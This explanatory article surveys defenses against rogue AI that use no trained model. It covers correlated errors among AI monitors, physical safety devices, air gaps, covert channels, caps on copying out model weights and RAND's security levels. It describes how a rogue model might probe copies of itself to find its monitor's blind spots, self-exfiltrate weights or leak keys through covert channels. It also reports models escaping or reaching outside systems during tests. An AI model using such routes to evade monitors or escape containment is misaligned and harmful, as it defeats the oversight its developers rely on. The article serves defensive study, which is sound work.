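# Defenses against rogue AI that do not depend on AI models

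## Why defenses that do not rely on AI models matter

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorize, despite their efforts to stop it. Many of the safeguards that companies build against rogue AI are themselves AI models, which monitor what another model writes or does and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Other safeguards, such as locked rooms, disconnected networks, mathematical proofs about software, ciphers, tamper-resistant chips and liability law, involve no trained model. They are all older than modern AI, and whether they work depends little on it.

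The main argument for defenses that do not rely on AI models is that AI models tend to share flaws, so a rogue model that gets past one AI guard may be able to get past all of them. Steel doors and ciphers also have weaknesses, but those weaknesses do not come from training data.

### Where the shared flaws come from

Most leading AI systems are foundation models or adaptations of one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. A language model gets its broad training largely by predicting words in a huge body of text, and it picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning in the process. Developers then adapt it with a smaller amount of further training, or just with written instructions. A customer-service assistant, a coding agent and the monitor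 that screens the coding agent's work can all be adaptations of the same base model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its base, which makes the base a single point of failure.

Buying the monitor from a different company avoids a shared base model, but the monitor and the AI it watches will still have a lot in common. Companies train on much of the same public text. Nearly all use the Transformer, a neural-network design from 2017, and they finish their models with similar kinds of feedback from human raters or other AI systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that shared training data made separately built systems more likely to fail on the same cases.

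*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. It excluded questions that either model got right because accurate models often agree simply by being correct. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer or an architecture raised the rate by several percentage points. When more accurate models were both wrong, they also gave the same answer more often, even after controlling for developer and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that also accounts for the probability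 each model puts on each answer.

The overlap varies a great deal with the task, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. Anyone who wants to count on AI monitors being independent would have to test this on the attacks that matter.

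### Why a rogue model might know where the guards are weak

Shared flaws matter more because a rogue model chooses its attacks rather than attacking at random. If it descends from the same base model as its monitor, it can look for the monitor's blind spots by testing itself, without access to the monitor. When a fresh copy of the rogue model reviews sabotaged code and detects no problem, that code has a decent chance of getting past the monitor too. The rogue model's training data may also have included published research on how monitors fail.

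A monitor can also be more lenient toward models similar to it. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% versus 41%). Across all nine graders, scores rose with similarity to the grader, even after correcting for accuracy. None of the graded models was trying to evade a monitor, so how well a capable rogue model could exploit this similarity can only be inferred.

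### Learned and non-learned defenses

A learned defense is a safeguard that depends on training a model, while a non-learned defense is one that does not, such as a lock, a proof, a cipher or a law.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes using both learned and non-learned defenses to protect one agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Its example of a learned defense is a guard model, a small model trained to spot signs of attack, such as a sentence in a document that reads like a command. Its non-learned example is a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the agent's model that intercepts each action before it happens. The engine might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. These rules depend only on the purchase amount, so clever wording can't change how the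 engine applies them.

Because fixed rules are rigid, they can't take context into account. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for, or it may be a leak, and the two are hard to distinguish with a simple rule. A guard model can often distinguish them, but a novel attack can fool it. Díaz and colleagues therefore want to use both fixed rules and guard models.

British government advice favors fixed rules more strongly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers of systems that use large language models (LLMs) to focus more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what a system can do. The reason is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language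 model just predicts what comes next from all the text so far. Training can therefore make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but it doesn't eliminate the vulnerability. This may be the clearest example of a shared flaw, because every current language model has it and changing suppliers does not help.

### Correlated failure

Developers are adopting defense in depth, which means layering safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025). How much protection this adds depends on correlated failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a cause.

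Suppose, for illustration, that three AI monitors watch an agent and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share every flaw, they all miss the same attacks, so 10% get through, just as with one monitor. Adding a non-learned barrier that fails 20% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the monitors' flaws, cuts that share fivefold to 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, even though the barrier fails twice as often as each monitor.

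Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the same arithmetic to ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. They then examined which of seven conditions would defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe. The three that fit most easily into current practice (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one) shared almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they based it on reasoning about each technique, without experiments.

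Real AI judges fall between the two extremes, and the best ones fall uncomfortably close to the bad end. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. When one judge erred, another erred too in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate that independence predicts. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges,

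n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for three judges gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The majority vote shows the same thing. Three independent judges at 92% would reach the right verdict by majority about 98% of the time, and these three managed 93.3%.

Some of the correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for which questions the other top models found hard, the correlation among six leading judges fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. In a small experiment, they found that one common type of feedback training was not to blame, and the cause remains unknown. Adding more models does not fix the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the estimates of different small models. At that level, thirty estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

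*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 science problems, and inspection confirmed four of these shared errors. In one of them, every model followed the usual convention of reporting an enthalpy per mole, but the problem called for something else. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, notes that an operator who sees several agents agree with high confidence has no sign that anything went wrong. The institute recommends adding human review and rule-based checks.

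*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that having one algorithm make all the decisions in a field is less of a problem than critics suppose. It covers hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the main worry is that one system will shut the same people out everywhere. The argument does not carry over easily to settings where a capable adversary is searching for an error that the systems share.

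### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a defense independent of AI may have any of three questions in mind, and a defense can do well on one and badly on another.

Does the defense share the models' flaws? A guard model probably does, to some degree. A $500 limit does not.

The arithmetic behind a spending limit does not weaken as the attacker's skill grows, but the software that enforces the limit may, since a better attacker is more likely to find a bug in it or a route to the money that avoids it.

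A defense that contains no AI model can still have flaws that AI models share if models designed, built, checked or operated it. For example, if a coding agent wrote a policy engine and a second model reviewed it, the engine may contain a mistake that both models are prone to make. A rogue model of similar origin would be well placed to find that mistake.

A defense that shares no flaws with AI models can still weaken as attackers become more skilled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that Anthropic describes as "known primarily for its security". Human programmers made that mistake some two decades before foundation models existed, so it did not come from training a model. But OpenBSD had been protected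 partly because nobody had looked hard enough in the right place, and that protection ended when a sufficiently skilled model did. The maintainers have since patched the flaw, so the same skill also helped the defense. Encryption involves no training either, and better mathematics can weaken it, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported for one signature scheme that was not yet protecting any live system.

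The barrier's 20% failure rate in the worked example therefore holds only for a certain level of attacker. If a more capable attacker gets through 80% of the time, the combined failure rate rises from 2% to 8%, and the barrier adds little protection even though it shares no flaws with the monitors. The layers also stop being independent, because attacker skill is a common cause of failure in both. An attacker good enough to fool the monitors is more likely than most to be good enough to break the barrier.

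### Many weak layers or one strong one

Skeptics of defense in depth make the related objection that, against an intelligent adversary, several weak layers can be worse than one strong, simple one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five cheap safeguards each let through 30% of ordinary attackers, independently, and that a single strong barrier costing as much as all five lets through 2%. Together the five let through about 0.24% (0.3 to the fifth power), so they do about eight times better than the barrier against ordinary attackers. An attacker who beats each cheap safeguard 95% of the time, however, gets through all five 77% of the time, but gets past the strong barrier only 2% of the time if its failure rate does not depend on the attacker's skill. Each added safeguard is also one more thing to configure and usually more code, which may contain a hole of its own, and five interacting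 parts are harder to reason about than one.

The objection has limits. Weak layers can slow an attacker or set off an alarm, and either may be enough if somebody responds in time. The arithmetic also leaves out the risk that the argument for the single strong barrier contains an error, in which case there is no other barrier to fall back on.

Still, the objection seems mostly right for defenses against rogue AI, because the attackers that matter are capable. A safeguard is not worth adding just because it contains no trained model. An old firewall full of undiscovered bugs, for example, adds little against an attacker who finds bugs easily. The better candidates are barriers that would hold even if the attacker knew everything about them, and that are simple enough for people to check without a model's help. Weaker layers make sense after that if they fail for different reasons or give warning.

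## Physical limits and mechanical safety devices

Some of these barriers rely directly on physics. A valve held shut by a steel spring opens at the same pressure no matter who is attacking, and an attacker gains little from reading the spring's data sheet. But people often call something physically impossible when they only mean that today's machines can't do it. That difference matters if the attacker may be a better engineer than the defenders.

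### Limits that bind everyone

No signal travels faster than light, so an AI running in Virginia needs at least about a tenth of a second to send a command to a machine in Singapore and see the result. An electrical relay next to the machine can cut its power faster than that, so a remote attacker can't outpace the relay, although code the attacker has already planted on site might.

Plant designers can limit the worst possible accident because nobody can create energy or matter from nothing. A tank holding ten tonnes of chlorine can't release more than that, and a pump can't push harder than its motor allows. Storing less chlorine or fitting a smaller motor therefore limits the damage any attacker can do.

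Any AI also needs chips and electricity, but the amount needed for a given task falls as chips and algorithms improve. A rogue model may therefore not always need a large data center.

### The energy cost of guessing a key

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The memory could hold a 0 or a 1 before the erasure but only a 0 afterwards, so its entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much, which happens through the release of heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025). Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto tested this in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015) with a memory made from a single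 microscopic particle that could sit in either of two positions. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell and then leveled off at Landauer's bound.

The bound gives a minimum energy for breaking a cipher by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A counter that erased just one bit per step would use about 10¹⁸ joules, or 270 terawatt-hours, to run through them all. The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That minimum covers only the counting, and testing a single key takes thousands of bit operations. Modern computers use about a billion times the minimum energy, so the counting alone would take roughly nine million years of the world's present electricity output.

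Counting to 2²⁵⁶ at room temperature would take about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules even at the Landauer bound, more than a trillion times the roughly 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules the Sun will radiate over its whole life. A colder computer would need less energy per bit, but the total would still far exceed the Sun's output. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* calculates that 32 years of the Sun's entire output would let a computer as cold as empty space count to 2¹⁹².

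Reversible computing is a loophole in this argument. A reversible computer never erases information, so it could in principle run every step backwards and avoid the minimum heat that Landauer's principle sets for erasure. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) cites an experiment in which reversible operations released much less heat than the bound. Physicists still argue about the details. The same paper cites a 2021 review that applies the bound even to reversible quantum operations, while *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* describes a way to erase information using angular momentum instead of energy. Nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near large enough for a key search.

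Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, reduces the steps needed to find one key among N to about √N, so a 128-bit search takes about 2⁶⁴ steps and a 256-bit search about 2¹²⁸. A machine that took a billion such steps per second would need nearly 600 years for the 128-bit key and about 10²² years for the 256-bit one. Splitting the search among a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster.

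Bremermann's limit is looser but applies even to reversible machines. It comes from relativity and quantum mechanics, and it caps how many bits a given mass can process per second. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit, could count to 2²⁵⁶ in about two minutes. Goucher noted on a cryptography mailing list in 2021 that fundamental physics therefore rules out searching 512-bit keys but not 256-bit ones.

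The Landauer calculation is a strong argument against key search on any computer that erases information as it runs, which covers practically every computer in use, but it doesn't rule out key search on a computer that avoids erasure. This exception seems unimportant in practice, because a sensible attacker would look for a flaw in the cipher's mathematics or steal the key instead.

### How a pressure relief valve works

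Mechanical safety devices use simpler physics. A pressure relief valve sits on a vessel or pipe and lets fluid out before the pressure can burst it. Flower and Wills, in *Seven Deadly Sins*, describe the valve as a balance of forces. If a spring presses a disc onto a 5-square-centimeter opening with 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person, the valve opens when the pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside by about 10 bar.

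1. The vessel normally runs at 8 bar. Force is pressure times area, so the gas pushes up on the disc with 400 newtons and the spring keeps the valve shut.
2. An attacker takes over the plant's controls, closes the outlet and leaves the heater on. When the pressure passes 10 bar, the upward push exceeds 500 newtons and the disc lifts.
3. The escaping gas now presses on a wider area of the disc than before. The extra push holds the valve open.
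4. The pressure falls until the spring overcomes the push, and the valve closes again.

The valve works without a computer, so a remote attacker has nothing to reprogram. It can still fail, for example if its parts corrode or water collects in the outlet pipe. Flower and Wills show a valve mounted sideways on a compressor, where vibration made the spring wear through the housing. Someone on site could also jam the valve on purpose.

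Steam turbines have long used a mechanical device to stop them from spinning too fast. A spring holds a weight on the shaft, and the weight moves outward as the shaft speeds up. Above a set speed, the weight strikes a lever that closes the steam valve. *Spring-Based Cybersecurity*, an article by the safety consultancy Kenexis, notes that designers have recently begun to use programmable controllers instead.

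Where no mechanical device fits, engineers can build a hardwired interlock, a fixed circuit that forces a safe action when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, a sensor might report a reactor's temperature as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Kenexis suggests splitting that signal so that it also feeds a simple relay. When the current passes the limit, the relay cuts power to a valve's control circuit, and the valve opens to release the reactor's pressure, whatever the programmable controller is doing. Kenexis calls this path hack-proof, but that overstates its security if the sensor is a digital device that somebody can recalibrate over the network.

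### Why an attacker is worse than bad luck

A relief valve can work perfectly and still be too small. Engineers size it by listing events that could raise the pressure, such as a fire or a blocked outlet, and calculating how much fluid each would force through the valve. The most widely used standard, API 521 from the American Petroleum Institute, does not require them to plan for two unrelated causes at once, such as an operator closing the wrong valve during a power failure, because it considers this too unlikely. Flower and Wills think engineers already use this rule too readily, for example when one of the two causes is a switch that broke months ago without anyone noticing.

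An attacker can cause two events in the same minute that together exceed a safety valve's capacity. This weakness of mechanical protection is easier to exploit with more knowledge of the plant. The remedy is to size the valve for any combination of events that the control system could be made to cause.

The same problem affects the calculations that plants use to show they are safe. Suppose a dangerous pressure surge starts by chance once in ten years, and three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time. The expected rate of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01³ per year, or one in ten million years. If an attacker can switch off two of the safeguards over the network, only the third still protects the plant. If the attacker can also start the surge at will, the once-in-ten-years figure no longer applies, and each attack has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

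In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) reviewed six standard methods of hazard analysis for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They found that all six assume that safety controls work and that nobody has altered them. They advise giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach digitally, and using ordinary failure rates only for the rest.

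### Designing out the worst outcome

Cyber-informed engineering turns this advice into a design method. Researchers began to define it in 2017, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2022) adopted it as a national strategy for the energy sector. It assumes that an attacker may get past ordinary cybersecurity and reach the operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment), and it tries to limit the physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* lists twelve principles, the first of which is to identify the functions that would cause a catastrophe if somebody misused them.

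In *A National Secure-by-Design Strategy*, Wright, Bochman and Ohrt (2023) describe an imagined water utility that wants to run remote pumps through a cloud service. Its engineers conclude that the worst thing an attacker inside that service could do is start and stop the pumps so quickly that they break. A $50 analog time-delay relay in the pump's controller prevents this. The attacker could presumably still turn the pumps off, but staff can recover from that far sooner than from broken pumps.

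In *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025) describe a procedure in which a team writes down what a system is for, then lists in order every reading, setting and command it uses. For each item, the team asks what would happen if an attacker falsified it, then looks for a fix. One of their examples is a large battery whose controller disconnects a module when its temperature exceeds a stored maximum. An attacker could disable this protection by raising the maximum. A thermal fuse wired into the module would provide the same protection without a stored number that an attacker could change.

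Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank the possible fixes. Removing the digital function altogether works best but is rarely possible. The next best option is to replace it with something less open to misuse. Engineered controls such as a manual override are third, and they must not depend on anything digital. Written procedures are cheap but weaker. Some replacements also cost very little. For example, Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, suggest motor drives whose settings people change with small switches on the device instead of through software.

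Lampe and Gold also identify poor scalability as the method's main drawback. Each control fits one situation, so an engineer has to study each kind of plant. Relays also can't be rolled out to a thousand sites overnight, as a software update can.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

Many plants now rely on a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when a reading crosses a limit. In 2017 attackers targeted one at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies as Petro Rabigh in Saudi Arabia. They gained remote access to the workstation engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex, and installed malware, now known as Triton, to reprogram them.

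The Triton malware altered the controllers' firmware in memory, which could have left the plant without an emergency shutdown when it needed one, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Instead, some controllers went into a failed safe state and shut the process down, and the owner started an investigation (findings of the security firm FireEye, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure*, 2017). Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017) reports that FireEye's experts thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident.

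The controllers did have a physical barrier, a front-panel key that protects the memory from changes unless somebody turns it to program mode. The malware needed program mode to deliver its payload, and somebody had left the key in that position. The plant had also connected the safety system to a network that the attackers could reach. A Schneider representative gave this account in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. The company had an interest in blaming its customer, but the security firm Dragos also found the key in program mode.

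A spring-operated trip can't be reprogrammed, but a software trip needs some way for engineers to change it, and an attacker can use the same way in. The plant then depends on people removing the key that allows programming every time, for decades. Patches don't fully solve the problem. Schneider fixed the flaw in its safety controllers in a June 2018 release, but the FBI was still warning in 2022 that older controllers remained in use. Programmable trips do have advantages, such as combining several readings to avoid needless shutdowns. It makes sense to use them alongside a mechanical device that guards against the worst outcome, but it seems reckless to let them replace it.

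Attacks like Triton may have been rare because they take so long to prepare. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reported that the Triton attackers spent almost a year inside a second facility before reaching its safety workstation. It noted that such attacks often take years because the attackers must learn the industrial process and build their own tools. An AI that could do that work in days would remove much of this protection.

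### Physics that nobody knows yet

A superhuman attacker might understand physics better than anyone alive, and so might do things that people wrongly think are impossible. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) compares this to a chimp that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

The chimp's mistake, though, was failing to imagine how humans could reach it. It wasn't a mistake about the laws of physics, since arrows and ladders obey the same laws as branches do.

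Any new physical theory would also have to agree with existing measurements. Bridges designed with Newton's equations still stood after relativity replaced his mechanics. If an AI found a deeper theory, a spring-loaded valve that opens at 10 bar would still open at that pressure. Surprises are more likely at energies or distances far from those in a chemical plant, and an attacker would probably need unusual equipment to exploit them.

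*Contra EY*, an online essay, argues that even a very intelligent AI couldn't build new technology by thought alone, because inventors need trial and error. If so, defenders would have some chance of noticing the experiments. But models can replace many experiments, which leaves fewer to notice. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes that once took laboratories months or years to work out. However, AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory results, and no similar data exists for undiscovered physics.

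The objection is therefore weak against a claim such as "the pressure in this vessel won't exceed 11 bar as long as this valve works and is large enough", which rests on a few facts that engineers can measure. It is much stronger against a claim such as "no signal can leave this room", because anyone making it needs to have thought of every route a signal could take.

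## Air gaps and one-way connections

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, meant to stop any signal from entering or leaving. Operators use air gaps for military networks, nuclear plants and other systems where a break-in could be disastrous. An air gap could keep a rogue model on the internet away from a turbine's controls, or keep a model that its developers don't trust inside the building where it runs. The turbine's operators mainly worry about incoming signals, and the model's developers about outgoing ones.

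### Degrees of separation

The weakest common form of separation is segmentation, which divides a network into parts and puts a firewall between them to pass or block traffic according to rules. The parts are still physically connected, so segmentation works only if the rules are right and the firewall's software has no flaw that an attacker can exploit.

A data diode is a much stronger barrier. It typically sends data through an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. Changing the software on either side can't make data flow backwards, because the sensor end has nothing to transmit with. Ordinary network connections don't work over a diode, since the sender normally waits for the receiver to confirm that each batch of data arrived. Operators therefore run a program at each end that acts as the other party to the connection, and they often send data more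 than once in case some gets lost.

A power company can point the diode outward, so that engineers at headquarters can watch the turbines but nobody can send the turbines a command through it. An intelligence agency can point it inward, so that documents come in but secrets can't leave by the same route. An inward diode will also carry an infected file, although the malware can't send anything back through it. An AI developer could use an inward diode to supply an untrusted model with fresh data, but the model's answers couldn't come out through it. Somebody would have to read them on a screen inside or carry them out.

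A full air gap removes every data cable, along with the wireless hardware that most computers contain. No attacker, however capable, can send data through a cable that has been removed. But almost every useful system needs some data to go in or out, and people have to carry it.

### What still crosses the gap

Staff bring in software updates and take out reports on USB drives. Contractors plug in laptops to service machines, and new equipment arrives with its supplier's software already installed. Staff also carry knowledge in their heads, and an attacker can bribe or deceive them.

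Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap to damage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It could spread on USB drives. Once inside, it looked for the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, then changed the centrifuges' speeds while operators saw normal readings. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cites a Yahoo News account that the attackers compromised five suppliers and set up several front companies so that one mechanic could enter Natanz and deliver the malware with a USB device.

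The air gap made the attack far more expensive and denied the attackers a live connection, though it did not save the centrifuges. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* points out that malware on a USB drive can carry out only the attack its makers planned, and that they do not learn immediately whether it worked. AI could weaken this advantage. Some models are small enough to fit on a USB drive, and one that could examine its surroundings and adapt would need less outside guidance. It would still need a computer inside the plant powerful enough to run it.

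Stuxnet's use of USB drives was typical. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware toolkits, spanning 15 years, that were then known to target air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all did some form of spying. RAND, citing the same research, reports that almost half ran automatically when somebody plugged in the drive, and that many operated for years before anyone detected them. The list covers only toolkits that somebody found, so it may miss routes that leave less evidence.

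Later cases have followed the same pattern. ESET (2024) reported that the group GoldenJackal used one toolkit against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and another against a European government organization between 2022 and 2024. ESET considered it unusual for one group to deploy two toolkits for air-gapped systems within five years.

All 17 toolkits in the 2021 survey depended on USB drives, so closing that route would help a great deal. ESET recommends removing USB ports altogether, or keeping them only on machines that need them and cleaning every drive before it goes in. Removing the ports avoids relying on cleaning software, which may have flaws of its own.

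Air gaps seem to reduce break-ins overall. South Korea began separating government networks from the internet in 2008, and *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo et al., 2023) cites reports from the government and financial authorities that security incidents fell significantly after separation rules took effect. Those authorities had an interest in the policy's success, and hackers still got into the defense ministry in 2016.

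### Covert channels

A covert channel sends data through something that nobody designed for communication. Computers give off radio waves, light, sound, heat, magnetic fields and vibration, and *SmartAttack* (2025) lists experiments that used each of them to get data out of an air-gapped machine. Software on the machine varies one of these emissions to represent ones and zeros, and a nearby device detects the changes.

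The table gives some measured rates. The figures for radio, light and heat come from *LED-it-GO* (2017), and the ultrasound figure comes from a 2013 experiment that *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) describes. The last two columns give the calculated time to send a 256-bit encryption key and a one-terabyte file, which is about the size of a large AI model.

| Medium | Rate | Distance | Time to send a key | Time to send a terabyte |
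|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 4,800 bits per second | about 5–10 m | 0.05 seconds | 53 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | line of sight | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |
| Ultrasound | 20 bits per second | 19 m | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 114 million years |

These channels are far too slow to copy a large model. Even if the radio channel were a hundred times faster, copying a terabyte would take about six months. But the channels are fast enough to carry a password or a key, and RAND warns that a stolen key could let an attacker decrypt a copy of the model obtained some other way.

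Researchers keep finding new ways to get data out of air-gapped computers. *SPECTER* (2026) describes one in which a computer sends a message by switching the power to its USB ports, and a phone plugged into it reads the message from changes in the phone's charging state. Defenders therefore can't rely on blocking a list of known channels. Broad measures work better, such as metal shielding against radio, distance, and a ban on phones and other devices near the machine.

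An attacker usually has to prepare both ends of a covert channel. Park and colleagues assume that the attacker has already infected a computer inside the air gap, has a receiver within range outside it, and faces no interference. These conditions are hard to meet all at once, which probably helps explain why the toolkits in ESET's survey used USB drives instead.

A rogue AI that its developers are holding behind an air gap could meet these conditions somewhat more easily, because the untrusted software is already inside. It would still need control of hardware that can produce the signal, which a careful developer would withhold, and a human accomplice or compromised device nearby to receive it. An air gap does not prevent leaks between programs that share a chip.

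### Capping how fast a model can leave

To run somewhere else, a rogue model would need a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it can do. Because the weights of a leading model fill a very large file, defenders can make the connection fast enough for the model's answers but too slow for copying out the weights.

A one-terabyte file takes just under three hours to send over a link that carries 100 megabytes a second, but 1,000 days under a cap of one gigabyte a day. One gigabyte holds roughly 170 million words of English, so the cap would barely affect a research team that needs only text.

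A thief can shorten the 1,000 days by compressing the weights. If the file stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits leaves only 250 gigabytes to copy, which takes 250 days. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. It adds that many models consist of partly separate "experts", so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from only a quarter of the weights. That would cut the 250 days to about 63. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which in this example means at most 100 days. The cap therefore gives defenders a few months to notice the theft.

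The cap has to apply to all connections combined, and it should be physical. RAND suggests cables with limited capacity, since an attacker who controls the software could remove a software limit. A cable's limit also applies to any sender, including a spy, a careless employee or the model itself.

A cap on outbound data does not stop small leaks. A message to an accomplice needs only a few kilobytes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some technical know-how can leave in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A thief can also train an imitation on the model's answers without copying the weights.

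### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and proposed five levels of protection for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Isolation and limits on output |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers in guarded data centers |
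| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces, an isolated network, or an output cap of about 1% of the weights' size per year |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, with hardware capping output at about 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, from which at most 50 gigabytes may leave per month |

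A cap of 5% a year means that a full copy takes 20 years, if the developer calculates the percentage from the 4-bit version, as RAND advises. The SL5 limit looks surprisingly loose, because a 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model could leave in five months, but several people must review and approve anything that leaves the SL5 network. SL5 also allows developers to keep the weights in tamper-resistant devices that never release them, instead of isolating the network fully.

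The experts disagreed sharply about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about output caps. Some considered them very useful, with almost no drawbacks, and others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

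*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, has since set out more detailed requirements. It describes an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside the company. Smaller enclaves within the network hold the weights, and a physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop theft even if everything else fails. The draft lists models that try to copy themselves out as a threat. It includes no measures specific to them, but its measures against states would also hinder them.

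The air gap in this design depends partly on cryptography, because the network can span several sites joined by encrypted long-distance links. The draft requires each link to have two encryption devices from different suppliers, which reduces the chance that one flaw defeats both. It does not settle whether this would keep out the most capable states.

### Gaps that were not there

An air gap offers no protection if somebody has connected the system without realizing it. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be isolated.

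In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked.

The earliest incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had known about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The same post contrasts these cases with one that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Better configuration would not have prevented that escape, but a physically disconnected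 machine would have been safe from both kinds of failure.

A simple program can catch an open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If the program gets through, the test doesn't start. RAND recommends running such attempts continually from SL4 upward. The program needs no AI model, but it finds only the routes it tries.

### What isolation costs

Software on an isolated system tends to fall behind, because somebody has to download each update elsewhere, check it and carry it in. An attacker who gets inside may then find flaws that others fixed long ago. But each update can also bring in malware, as Stuxnet's route through suppliers showed. AI that finds software flaws quickly makes this dilemma worse, because there are more updates to carry in.

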